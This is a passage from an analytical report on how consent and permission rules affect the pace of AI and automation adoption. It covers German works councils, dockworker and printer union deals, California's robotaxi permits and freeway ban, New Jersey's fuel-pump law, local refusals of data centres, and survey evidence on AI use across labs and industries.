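The works council's strongest right over software comes from a clause on surveillance, which requires an employer to get the council's agreement before introducing or using technical devices "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Germany's Federal Labour Court has long held that a device counts if it is capable of monitoring people, whatever the employer intends. In 2018 the court applied this to attendance records in an Excel spreadsheet. An employer would normally need the council's agreement for an AI assistant that logs who asked what, or for a system that scores calls in a call centre.

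Employers also need the council's agreement for general guidelines on whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, including guidelines that an AI system draws up. For other AI plans, they only have to inform and consult the council. Since 2021 the law has presumed that a council needs an outside expert to assess AI, and the employer pays for that expert.

Works councils' right of consent does not cover every use of AI at work. In Hamburg, an employer let staff use ChatGPT through a web browser with their own private accounts, and the works council asked the labour court to stop it. The court refused in January 2024 because the employer couldn't see what staff typed and so couldn't use the tool to monitor them. The slightly perverse result is that a company that buys a secure, managed AI system will probably need the council's consent, while one that lets staff use their own accounts may not.

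The council has no comparable veto over job cuts. In companies with more than 20 employees, management must negotiate with the council before a mass layoff or a fundamental change in working methods. The council can't force management to drop the plan, but it can insist on compensation for those who lose their jobs. Jack Dorsey could have cut 40 per cent of Block's staff in Germany too, but he would have had to negotiate first. A council worried about jobs may therefore raise objections about monitoring, where it does have a veto.

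If the two sides can't agree, either can call a conciliation board. Employer and council appoint equal numbers of members and try to agree on a neutral chair, often a labour judge. If they can't, a court picks one, which usually takes some weeks, or longer if someone appeals. The board first votes without the chair. If the vote is tied, the board deliberates again and the chair casts the deciding vote. For matters that need the council's agreement, the decision replaces that agreement and binds both sides.

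The law sets no deadline for deciding a dispute. A simple one might take two or three months, and a complicated one over software might take half a year or more. Meanwhile, the works council can ask a court to keep the system switched off. The resulting delay is similar to the dockworkers' seven months, though less predictable. Many large companies shorten the delay by signing a framework agreement that covers a whole class of tools, so that a new chatbot needs only a quick check.

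Studies disagree on whether works councils slow the adoption of technology overall. In *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (2019), Genz, Bellmann and Matthes used a 2016 survey of German workplaces and found that those with a council had less digital technology than similar ones without. But where many employees did physically demanding work, councils seemed to encourage its adoption, presumably because the machines reduced physical strain.

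Belloc, Burdin and Landini, in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2023), studied more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries and found that, overall, those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and data-analysis software. Representatives may help adoption by getting staff to accept a change, or by bargaining for the training that makes it work.

Both studies compare workplaces that differ in many other ways, and the researchers can adjust only for the differences they measured. Both also use data from before generative AI. A robot that lifts car doors is much easier for a council to welcome than a program that does its members' jobs. Still, European workplaces with employee representatives have more robots, which would be odd if councils severely slowed the adoption of technology in general.

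### Two unions that sold their consent

Limits on automation often end when employers buy out the old rules in exchange for security for current workers.

Dockworkers on the Pacific Coast had built up rules that kept work gangs large and made them handle cargo more often than necessary. In October 1960 their union, led by Harry Bridges, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, which let employers bring in machines and drop the old rules with few restrictions. In return, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for the next five and a half years. Fully registered dockworkers were promised no layoffs, a guaranteed minimum income and money to retire early. Casual and partially registered workers did not get the same protection.

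The income guarantee turned out to be unnecessary. Trade grew, and then the Vietnam War filled the ports with military cargo, so there was enough work even with the new machines. The two sides renewed the agreement in 1966. By the time it expired in 1971, containers were taking over, and dockworkers struck for 134 days, partly over who would pack the containers.

Machines greatly reduced the work needed to move each ton of cargo, but they did not empty the docks. The coast had roughly 15,000 registered dockworkers around 1960 and 10,500 by 2002, a decline that came mostly through retirement, though the ports were handling far more cargo. By 2022, after two more decades of growing trade with Asia, the contract covered about 22,000 people, including casual workers.

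West Coast port employers bought the union's consent to automation in a 2008 contract that gave them an explicit right to automate terminals fully, but they found that they also needed consent from politicians. Journal of Commerce (2026) reports that union pressure has slowed automation at Los Angeles and Long Beach "to a snail's pace". People at the two ports say that a terminal has little chance with the public port commission unless it and the union approach the commission together.

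New York's newspaper printers held out longer and had less to bargain with at the end. They struck for 114 days in 1962 and 1963, partly over automation, and afterwards largely kept computers out of the rooms where they set type. By 1967 four of the city's seven main daily papers had disappeared. Television and the move to the suburbs also hurt the papers, so it is hard to say how much the printers contributed to the decline.

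In July 1974 the printers' union agreed to let *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* automate typesetting as they liked. In return, the papers guaranteed about 1,800 printers jobs for life. Even with the union's agreement, the *Times* took four years to install the new systems and retrain people. It set its last edition in hot metal type on 2 July 1978.

The printers kept their jobs, but the papers had little reason to replace those who retired or took buyouts, and the trade died out. The national union, founded in 1852, merged into the Communications Workers of America in 1987.

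Both unions protected current members at the expense of people who might have joined later. A similar agreement over AI would let an employer change its software quickly, while the jobs would disappear over a couple of decades as people left. Young people would notice first, because employers wouldn't be hiring. But a union can only get such terms in exchange for its consent if the employer can't operate without its members. Ships couldn't unload and newspapers couldn't print when these workers walked out, but an office whose work a model can already do wouldn't face the same pressure.

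### Few of the most exposed workers have a union

In 2024, unions represented 11.1 per cent of American employees. Only 5.9 per cent of private-sector workers were members, and the share was between 1 and 2 per cent in finance and in professional and technical services, where much of the work is reading, writing and calculating. Most American accountants and programmers therefore have no union to negotiate limits on automation, such as the ban on remote cranes that dockworkers can negotiate.

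Collective agreements cover a larger share of workers in Europe. In 2020 they covered about 26 per cent of British employees, most of whom worked in the public sector or for formerly state-owned industries. In Germany the figure was 49 per cent in 2024, though it was well below that in information and communication. Only about 7 per cent of eligible German workplaces have a works council, but these workplaces tend to be large, so councils represent around two fifths of private-sector employees. Most collective agreements deal with pay and hours, so employees may be covered by one that doesn't mention AI.

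Even where workers have no union, the law briefly delays mass dismissals. British employers must start consulting at least 30 days before the first dismissal if they plan 20 to 99 redundancies, and at least 45 days before if they plan 100 or more. In the US, employers with at least 100 workers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. They don't have to consult anyone, and a company that wants people to leave sooner can usually pay them for the 60 days and have them stop work immediately.

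## City and state permission: robotaxis, fuel pumps and data centres

Most American taxi and ride-hailing drivers have no union contract that could keep driverless cars out. But they can ask a city council or state legislature to block the cars, and in some places politicians have agreed.

Federal agencies set safety standards for vehicles and oversee recalls. States decide whether a car may drive without a person in it and how much say cities get.

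### Who has to agree in California

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, gives more than half a million driverless taxi rides a week across the US. To carry paying passengers in California, it has to deal with up to four bodies:

- The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and which ones. Waymo must apply again before it adds a new area.
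- The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether Waymo may charge for rides. It checks the company's insurance and its plan for keeping passengers safe, for example if a hostile person approaches the car.
- Cities can object, but they have no veto.
- Airports control their own roads and pick-up areas, so each needs a separate agreement. San Francisco's city government owns the main airport there, and so has a power over Waymo at the terminals that it lacks on the streets. The airport let Waymo map its roads in March 2025 and issued a permit for testing in stages that September. Passengers could use the service from January 2026.

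California has allowed companies to test self-driving cars with a driver under a 2012 law, and without one since April 2018. Waymo received the state's first driverless permit that October and limited its cars to five towns around its headquarters (Hawkins, 2018, *Waymo fully driverless car permit california dmv*).

It took nearly five more years before Waymo could charge for driverless rides. For the first two, it could not even have applied, because the CPUC adopted its rules on fares only in November 2020. Waymo then spent another two years testing, and charging for some rides with a safety driver, before it applied. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates from there:

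| Area | DMV approval | Application to CPUC | CPUC approval | Days at CPUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before December 2022 | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| San José and nearby | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
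| More of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

The first application needed a vote by the commissioners. Later ones go to staff, who only check that the safety plan follows the rules, and two of these took less than eight weeks.

The latest review took much longer, partly because staff waited until May to ask how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and what it does for riders during a major breakdown. Waymo replied within two weeks. But it had also waited 68 days after the DMV's approval to apply, about a quarter of the nearly nine months between the two approvals. Waymo had planned to welcome its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, according to CBS News, so the long review probably delayed it by a couple of months at most.

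San Diego's transit authority, which regulates the city's taxis, protested the application. It argued that stalled cars could block trolleys, that the taxi trade would suffer, and that cities should have a say. CPUC staff replied that these were objections to state policy, which they had no power to change. In September the city council passed a resolution calling for local control, according to The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint's *City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The resolution has no effect unless the state acts on it.

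Local officials have some narrower powers. In an emergency, they can close an area to driverless cars, and any car already inside must leave. Police officers can also report a driverless car's traffic violations to the DMV.

### California takes the freeways back

Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after several cars drove into closed construction zones. It then recalled its software and gradually resumed the rides from late July.

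On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered another closed construction zone, on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day one tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, although the order covers only California. The DMV has given no timetable for lifting the ban and first wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

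Waymo took years to get permission for freeway rides and lost it in six days, but it kept its permission to drive on city streets. A year earlier, it might have lost that too. Until April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). So in 2023, when cars from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise kept blocking streets, the DMV had to persuade the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the DMV accused the company of hiding part of the video. Cruise lost its driverless permits and never got them back, and General Motors stopped funding it.

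The new rules let the DMV restrict a company's area, hours, fleet or types of road. A regulator who can withdraw part of a permission takes less risk in granting it, so the rules may speed up approvals as well as restrictions.

The same rules opened California to driverless trucks of more than 10,000 pounds, which the state had previously banned regardless of how well they drove. A manufacturer must first test them for 500,000 miles with a driver and then for another 500,000 miles without one. A company with 20 trucks, each covering 100,000 miles a year, could finish both stages in six months, while a start-up with two trucks would need five years at the same rate.

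### Does the safety record contradict the ban?

Waymo calculates that, across 271 million miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77). For crashes with serious injuries, it puts the reduction at 95 per cent.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people must report to the police than for human drivers. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) notes that Austin was an exception, with a higher rate than human drivers. Waymo's own figures, which count injuries and run to mid-2026, show an 84 per cent reduction in Austin.

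These statistics have little bearing on the freeway ban, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. They also measure crashes, and none of the cars that entered the construction zone in November hit anyone, but the DMV was worried about what could happen to the people working there. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects that Waymo keeps changing its software, so many of the recorded miles were driven with versions it no longer uses.

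Even so, the difference on city streets is large enough that delay could lead to more injuries. If Waymo drove 20 million miles a year in a new city and matched its average record there, its cars would have about 62 fewer injury crashes a year than human-driven cars covering the same distance.

### Early states and late ones

Arizona's governor invited companies to test self-driving cars in 2015 and explicitly allowed cars without drivers in 2018. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, 34 months before California let it charge for driverless rides.

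Texas went further in 2017, when it allowed driverless cars and barred cities from regulating them. Yet Waymo did not open to the public in Austin until March 2025. For more than seven years it did not need the city's permission, but it still had to develop the software and decide where to send a limited number of cars.

California's stricter process has not kept Waymo small there either. Up to June 2026, 55 per cent of the company's driverless miles were in California and 34 per cent were in Phoenix. California has large, rich cities close to Waymo's engineers, and its rules, though slow, set out what the company had to do to get permission.

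Other places offered no such route:

- **New York.** State law requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel. New York City let Waymo test up to eight cars from August 2025, with a specialist behind the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis elsewhere in the state, but she withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. Taxi drivers' groups had opposed it.
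- **Boston.** In 2025 city councillors proposed an ordinance that would require a study of driverless cars and a human safety operator in every one. The Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, supported it. The dispute has since spread across the river. Petersen (2026), in *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*, reports that unions held a rally in Cambridge in October 2026 and that opponents warned a committee about lost jobs and safety.
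- **Washington, D.C.** Waymo announced in March 2025 that it would open there in 2026. The law required a human driver who could take over, and the council member in charge of transport wanted to see an overdue city study before changing it. At the start of 2026 the council had still not acted.
- **Minneapolis.** The council passed an ordinance requiring a human monitor in each driverless car, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. An attempt to override the veto failed on a 7–5 vote, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Supporters told MPR News, in *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026), that they would try again.

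Requiring a human monitor removes much of the reason to run a driverless taxi. Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, reports that the Minneapolis monitors would earn at least a minimum wage. If a monitor costs $20 an hour and the car gives two rides an hour, the rule adds $10 to each ride. Dockworkers won a similar rule for yard cranes through their union contract. Drivers without a contract have to ask a city council for such a rule, which, if passed, applies to every company in the city.

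### Ten cities, one at a time

Suppose ten cities of equal size allow robotaxis, one city every six months. In each city the service grows steadily and reaches full size after a year. The tenth city allows robotaxis four and a half years after the first, so the service takes five and a half years to reach full size nationwide.

With n cities, a gap of g years between openings, and f years for a city to fill, the total time is

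$$T=(n-1)g+f$$

| Years after the first city opens | Share of full national size | If all ten had opened at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 100% |
| 2 | 35% | 100% |
| 3 | 55% | 100% |
| 4 | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 5.5 | 100% | 100% |

The national total rises by only 20 percentage points a year, even though each city goes from no robotaxis to a full-size service within one year. Someone who saw only the national figures could easily conclude that people were slow to adopt robotaxis.

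Better technology would shorten the rollout only slightly. If each city took six months to fill rather than a year, covering the country would still take five years. Halving the time between city openings instead would cut the total to three and a quarter years.

A state can change this calculation by overriding its cities' rules, which lawyers call pre-emption. Suppose the ten cities are split evenly between two states, and each state decides for all its cities. If the second state gives permission six months after the first, the country reaches full deployment after 18 months. If the second state waits five years, full deployment takes six years, longer than when the cities decided separately, and the country spends four of those years at half that level. Pre-emption therefore speeds up deployment in Texas, but a city in New York State that wanted driverless taxis would still have to wait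 for the legislature. California's freeway order likewise applied to every city in the state at once.

Waymo has recently expanded much faster than in the example. It served five cities when the DMV approved its larger Californian area in November 2025, and Potter counts 15 metropolitan areas a year later. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) counts 13. Waymo therefore added roughly one area every five or six weeks. Several of the new areas are in Texas and Florida, where state law stops cities from banning the service.

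Waymo also chooses to expand in stages, testing in each new place, so a staggered rollout doesn't prove that permission rules caused the delays. An estimate of their effect should include the cities that could have opened in 2017 but had to wait for Waymo, as well as those where Waymo is now waiting for permission.

### The fuel pump that needs an attendant

New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949. In *The Jersey Pump Principle*, Dressel (2026) uses the ban as a warning to AI companies. According to Dressel, automatic shut-off nozzles had made self-service safe, but independent station owners and labour advocates wanted to protect their businesses and jobs.

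The law's stated purpose was fire safety, but Americans elsewhere have since filled their own tanks for decades without the fires that legislators feared. The station owners' reason for the law no longer applies either. Their trade association now wants to allow self-service because its members struggle to find attendants, and it backed a bill to do so in 2022.

New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol remains partly because people have come to like it. In a 2022 Rutgers University poll, 73 per cent of the state's residents preferred to have somebody else pump their petrol, so a politician who campaigned to repeal the law would be asking most voters to give up a service they prefer.

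Oregon banned self-service fuel pumps in 1951 and did not allow them statewide until August 2023, though it had earlier made exceptions for thinly populated counties. Stations in the more populous counties may still make only half their pumps self-service. They must staff the others and charge the same price at both.

Dressel says New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol protects "thousands of attendant jobs" but gives no source. A rough calculation makes the number plausible. New Jersey has around 3,000 petrol stations. If each keeps one attendant on duty for 16 hours a day, it needs 112 hours of work a week, or 2.8 full-time jobs, which makes about 8,400 jobs across the state. But the ban creates fewer jobs than this, because many stations would still employ someone at the till without it.

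The same attendant, at $16 an hour, costs the station $256 a day. If the station sells 4,000 gallons a day, that adds at most 6.4 cents a gallon, or 64 cents to a ten-gallon purchase. Economists who have studied these bans tend to put the effect at a few cents a gallon. New Jersey drivers had little chance of noticing it, because the state's fuel tax was among the lowest in the country until 2016 and its petrol was therefore often cheaper than in neighbouring states, even with the cost of attendants included.

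The ban may have lasted partly because, like the laws that make shops accept cash, it adds a small cost without preventing the sale. Hardly anyone will fight a legislature over 64 cents, but a rule that adds $10 to a taxi ride gives passengers and companies a much stronger reason to oppose it.

### Towns that refuse data centres

Local governments also control the supply of AI through planning permission for the data centres that run it. Residents object to the noise, the water use and the effect on their electricity bills, and a council can often stop a project by refusing to rezone the land.

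Such refusals became much more common in 2025. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 American data centre projects that developers cancelled that year after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. The cancelled projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, nearly a quarter of the average power that all American data centres used in 2023. The tracker Data Center Watch counted projects worth $98 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

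These totals look less alarming beside the $650 billion that Dressel estimates the four largest companies will invest in data centres and other infrastructure in 2026. The $98 billion also includes projects that were only delayed, and developers often find another site. In August 2025 the council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against bringing a large data centre project into the city, which would have given the project access to city water. The developer kept the site, outside the city limits, and redesigned the cooling to use less water.

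Unlike a town that refuses robotaxis, a town that refuses a data centre can still use the service, because the computers that run AI can be hundreds of miles away. Its residents avoid the noise and lose almost nothing, so other towns have every reason to refuse as well.

The effect on national computing capacity depends on whether developers can build elsewhere. Suppose capacity would otherwise double every year, but towns refuse a tenth of each year's new capacity and developers need an extra year to build it elsewhere. After one year, capacity is 1.9 times its starting level instead of twice, which puts the country about four weeks behind. The delay stays at about four weeks in later years because the previous year's delayed projects open while towns hold up new ones.

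If towns refused half the new capacity and developers never found other sites for it, capacity would grow by 50 per cent a year and take about 20 months to double. Everyone who uses AI would face higher prices or longer waits, including people in towns that had welcomed a data centre.

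## How fast AI has spread with and without approval requirements

An AI laboratory may need a town's permission to build a data centre, but it can let its researchers delegate work to AI agents immediately, without outside approval. The work is digital and the staff know the tools unusually well, so if work anywhere changes as fast as the technology allows, it should be there.

### Inside the AI laboratories

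METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives models tasks that skilled people have also been timed on. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

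The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than their estimated length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

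Most of METR's tasks are software tasks with answers that a computer can check. Models do worse at work that needs judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

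OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents finished without help 46 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better.

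AI models can complete much longer tasks in tests than in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models can complete in each setting at an 80 per cent success rate instead of 50 per cent. Extending METR's trend to the best models of September gives 26.7 hours in tests. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for its internal work, which would be about 12 minutes.

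The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam had to reconstruct the 26.7 hours from a different index of capability, and some of the tasks researchers give an agent may be impossible. Researchers also lose little by trying an agent on something it will probably fail at. But even if Naam's ratio is ten times too high, an agent that can do 27 hours of work in a test would reliably do only about two hours in the office.

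METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. However, this was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

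Anthropic's working methods changed much more than its rate of progress. The company estimates, partly from ratings by its model Claude, that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. By Amdahl's law, even if that 26 per cent took no time, the work as a whole would be only 1.35 times faster. If METR's estimate of 1.9 times is right, AI must also have sped up much of the work that people still led, or something else, such as more computing power, must have helped.

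People in these companies still approve some decisions. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post with the same main title, explained that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI imposes these approvals on itself, so it could drop them more easily than it could avoid waiting for experiments to finish.

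### Programmers and call centres

Programmers outside the laboratories have mostly had the same freedom to use AI, and the clearest change in their jobs is among the youngest. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the largest American payroll company. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers held steady or grew. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 13 per cent relative to those in less exposed jobs.

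AI may not explain all of the decline. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and cut back when interest rates rose, which would affect new graduates first. The decline remained after controlling for shocks to individual firms, but the two causes are hard to separate because they overlapped in time. Either way, employers did not need anyone's approval to stop hiring graduates.

Call centres are a better test, because they employ millions of people and few of their tasks need a licence. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts global call-centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. In each of the latest eight quarters, employment was lower than a year earlier, which had not happened in any earlier quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries,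 call-centre jobs grew alongside other office jobs until ChatGPT's release, but have since stalled or declined while other office jobs kept growing.

That is good evidence that something changed for call centres in particular, but the change is very slow. A fall of 5.3 per cent over about two and a half years is 2.2 per cent a year, and at that rate employment would take more than 30 years to halve. This is not a forecast, because the decline is getting steeper, but Citrini's scenario would require a decline many times faster.

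Employers could have cut call-centre jobs faster without dismissing anybody. Call centres commonly lose 30 per cent or more of their staff each year, so one that stopped hiring could shrink by nearly a third in twelve months.

Philippine outsourcing firms, which do much of this work for foreign companies, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and were still expanding, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes the economist Torsten Slok as saying of the industry that AI "is fueling its expansion". These reports don't necessarily contradict Revelio Labs, because work can move from expensive countries to cheaper ones while the total falls. Philippine outsourcing also includes work other than answering calls, such as accounting and programming.

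Customer service can change quickly, as it did at the Swedish payments company Klarna. Klarna launched an AI assistant in early 2024 and announced that the assistant had handled two thirds of customer service chats in its first month, the work of 700 people. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the company had cut costs so far that quality suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

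Klarna's first month of change happened at machine speed, but the call-centre industry as a whole has had the same kind of software available and has shrunk by about 5%. So the first half of the claim, that a digital process changes as fast as someone can rewrite the software, holds for a single willing company but not for a whole industry. Companies have to notice the opportunity, trust it, rewrite contracts and connect the software to their own systems, and some find, as Klarna did, that customers dislike the result.

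### What counts as using AI

Comparing industries requires surveys, and their estimates of how many companies use AI vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three American surveys from late 2025 that put adoption at 18, 41 and 78 per cent. All three could be right because they count different things.

The 18 per cent comes from the Census Bureau, which gives each firm equal weight. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 per cent of American firms but employ only 27 per cent of the workforce, so the Bureau's figure mostly describes small businesses. The 78 per cent is the share of workers whose employer uses AI in some way, including workers who don't use it themselves. The 41 per cent is the share of workers who say they use generative AI in their own jobs.

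Measured adoption also depends on the wording of the survey question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". When it changed this to "in any of its business functions", the share answering yes rose from about 10 to about 18 per cent, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Among manufacturers the new wording raised the figure by 159 per cent, presumably because a manufacturer that used AI only to write advertisements could now answer yes.

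FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment records, which avoid the problem of wording, and reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The records come from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and expense software, and its customers are unlikely to be typical. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the exact figure as 55.9 per cent and contrasts it with a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

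The EU's statistical office, Eurostat, asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use any of a list of AI technologies, such as software that generates text or recognises images. Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade surveyed 3,503 private firms with five or more employees by telephone between January and April 2026 for its *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms for a 2024 report.

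| Survey | What counts | Who counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | All firms with employees, equally weighted | 24.6% (September–October 2026) |
| Real-Time Population Survey, US | Using generative AI for one's own work | Workers | 41% (November 2025) |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, US | An executive says the firm uses AI | Firms, weighted by employees | 78% (November 2025) |
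| Ramp, US | Paying for an AI product that month | Ramp's business customers | 55.9% (September 2026) |
| McKinsey, 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Respondents, many at very large organisations | Nearly 90% (May–June 2026) |
| Eurostat | Use of at least one listed technology | Firms with ten or more employees, excluding finance | 20% (2025) |
| British government | Current use of AI | Private firms with five or more employees | 32% (January–April 2026) |
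| Bank of England and FCA | Current use of AI | 118 financial firms | 75% (2024) |

These results don't measure how much each firm uses AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but the executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and reduce employment by 0.7 per cent.

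In the British survey, the share of firms using AI doubled from 16 to 32 per cent in a year (Saxton, 2026, *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't*). Among firms that used AI, the share with at least some human input or checking of outputs fell from 84 to 81 per cent. Because adoption also doubled, the share of all firms that used AI without reporting any human check rose from 2.6 to 6.1 per cent.

Among firms using AI, under 1 per cent of large ones reported no human input at all, compared with 8 per cent of medium-sized ones (50 to 249 employees). Saxton guesses that AI reaches several teams in a medium-sized firm before anyone has the authority to oversee it. Firms that reported human input may still not check AI's work well, since one person glancing at an occasional output would be enough to count.

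### Why banks are ahead of builders

If approval requirements set the pace, heavily regulated industries should be the last to adopt AI. They aren't. The Census Bureau's figures for American firms, from U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), Allen and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, are as follows:

| Industry | Share of firms using AI | All firms at about the same time | When |
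|---|---|---|---|
| Information, including software | 39.7% | 19.8% | May 2026 |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | 19.8% | May 2026 |
| Professional services, including law and accounting | About 33% | 18% | December 2025 |
| Health care and social assistance | 27.6% | 24.6% | September–October 2026 |
| Retail | About 14% | 19.8% | May 2026 |

Software has the highest AI use, which fits the theory that approval requirements slow adoption. Finance doesn't fit, and neither does professional services, where lawyers and auditors need licences. Construction, farming and transport are near the bottom, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

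Health care is perhaps the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that approval requirements slow the spread of AI. The industry has many licences, privacy rules and compulsory signatures, yet it adopted AI faster than the rest of the economy. In November 2025, 18.1 per cent of health care firms used AI, compared with an average of 17.3 per cent. Eleven months later, health care was three percentage points ahead of the average.

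Finance also ranks near the top in other surveys. In the survey of workers, 63 per cent of those in finance used generative AI for work, slightly more than in professional services. The Bank of England and the FCA found that 75 per cent of financial firms used AI in 2024, up from 58 per cent in 2022. The gap between the 2024 figure and the 32 per cent for all British firms exaggerates finance's lead, because the 118 financial firms surveyed included many large ones, while the government's survey covers businesses with as few as five employees.

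Eurostat's survey leaves out finance but confirms the rest of the ranking. In 2025, about 62 per cent of EU firms in information and communication used AI, compared with about one in ten in construction.

Banks and builders differ in several ways that have nothing to do with regulation. Banks work mainly with data, while builders do physical work, such as bricklaying, that a language model can't do. Banks also tend to be bigger, and larger firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 per cent used it. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that 40.7 per cent of all firms with at least 250 employees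 were using AI by October 2026.

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* explains why a firm's size and wages affect whether AI is worth adopting. A firm has to pay to fit an AI system to its own work, and this cost is much the same whether the system replaces an hour of work a day or a thousand. In one example, a bakery's five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6 per cent of their time inspecting ingredients by eye. A camera system would save the bakery about $14,000 a year, which is less than the system would cost, while an industrial bakery might save millions.

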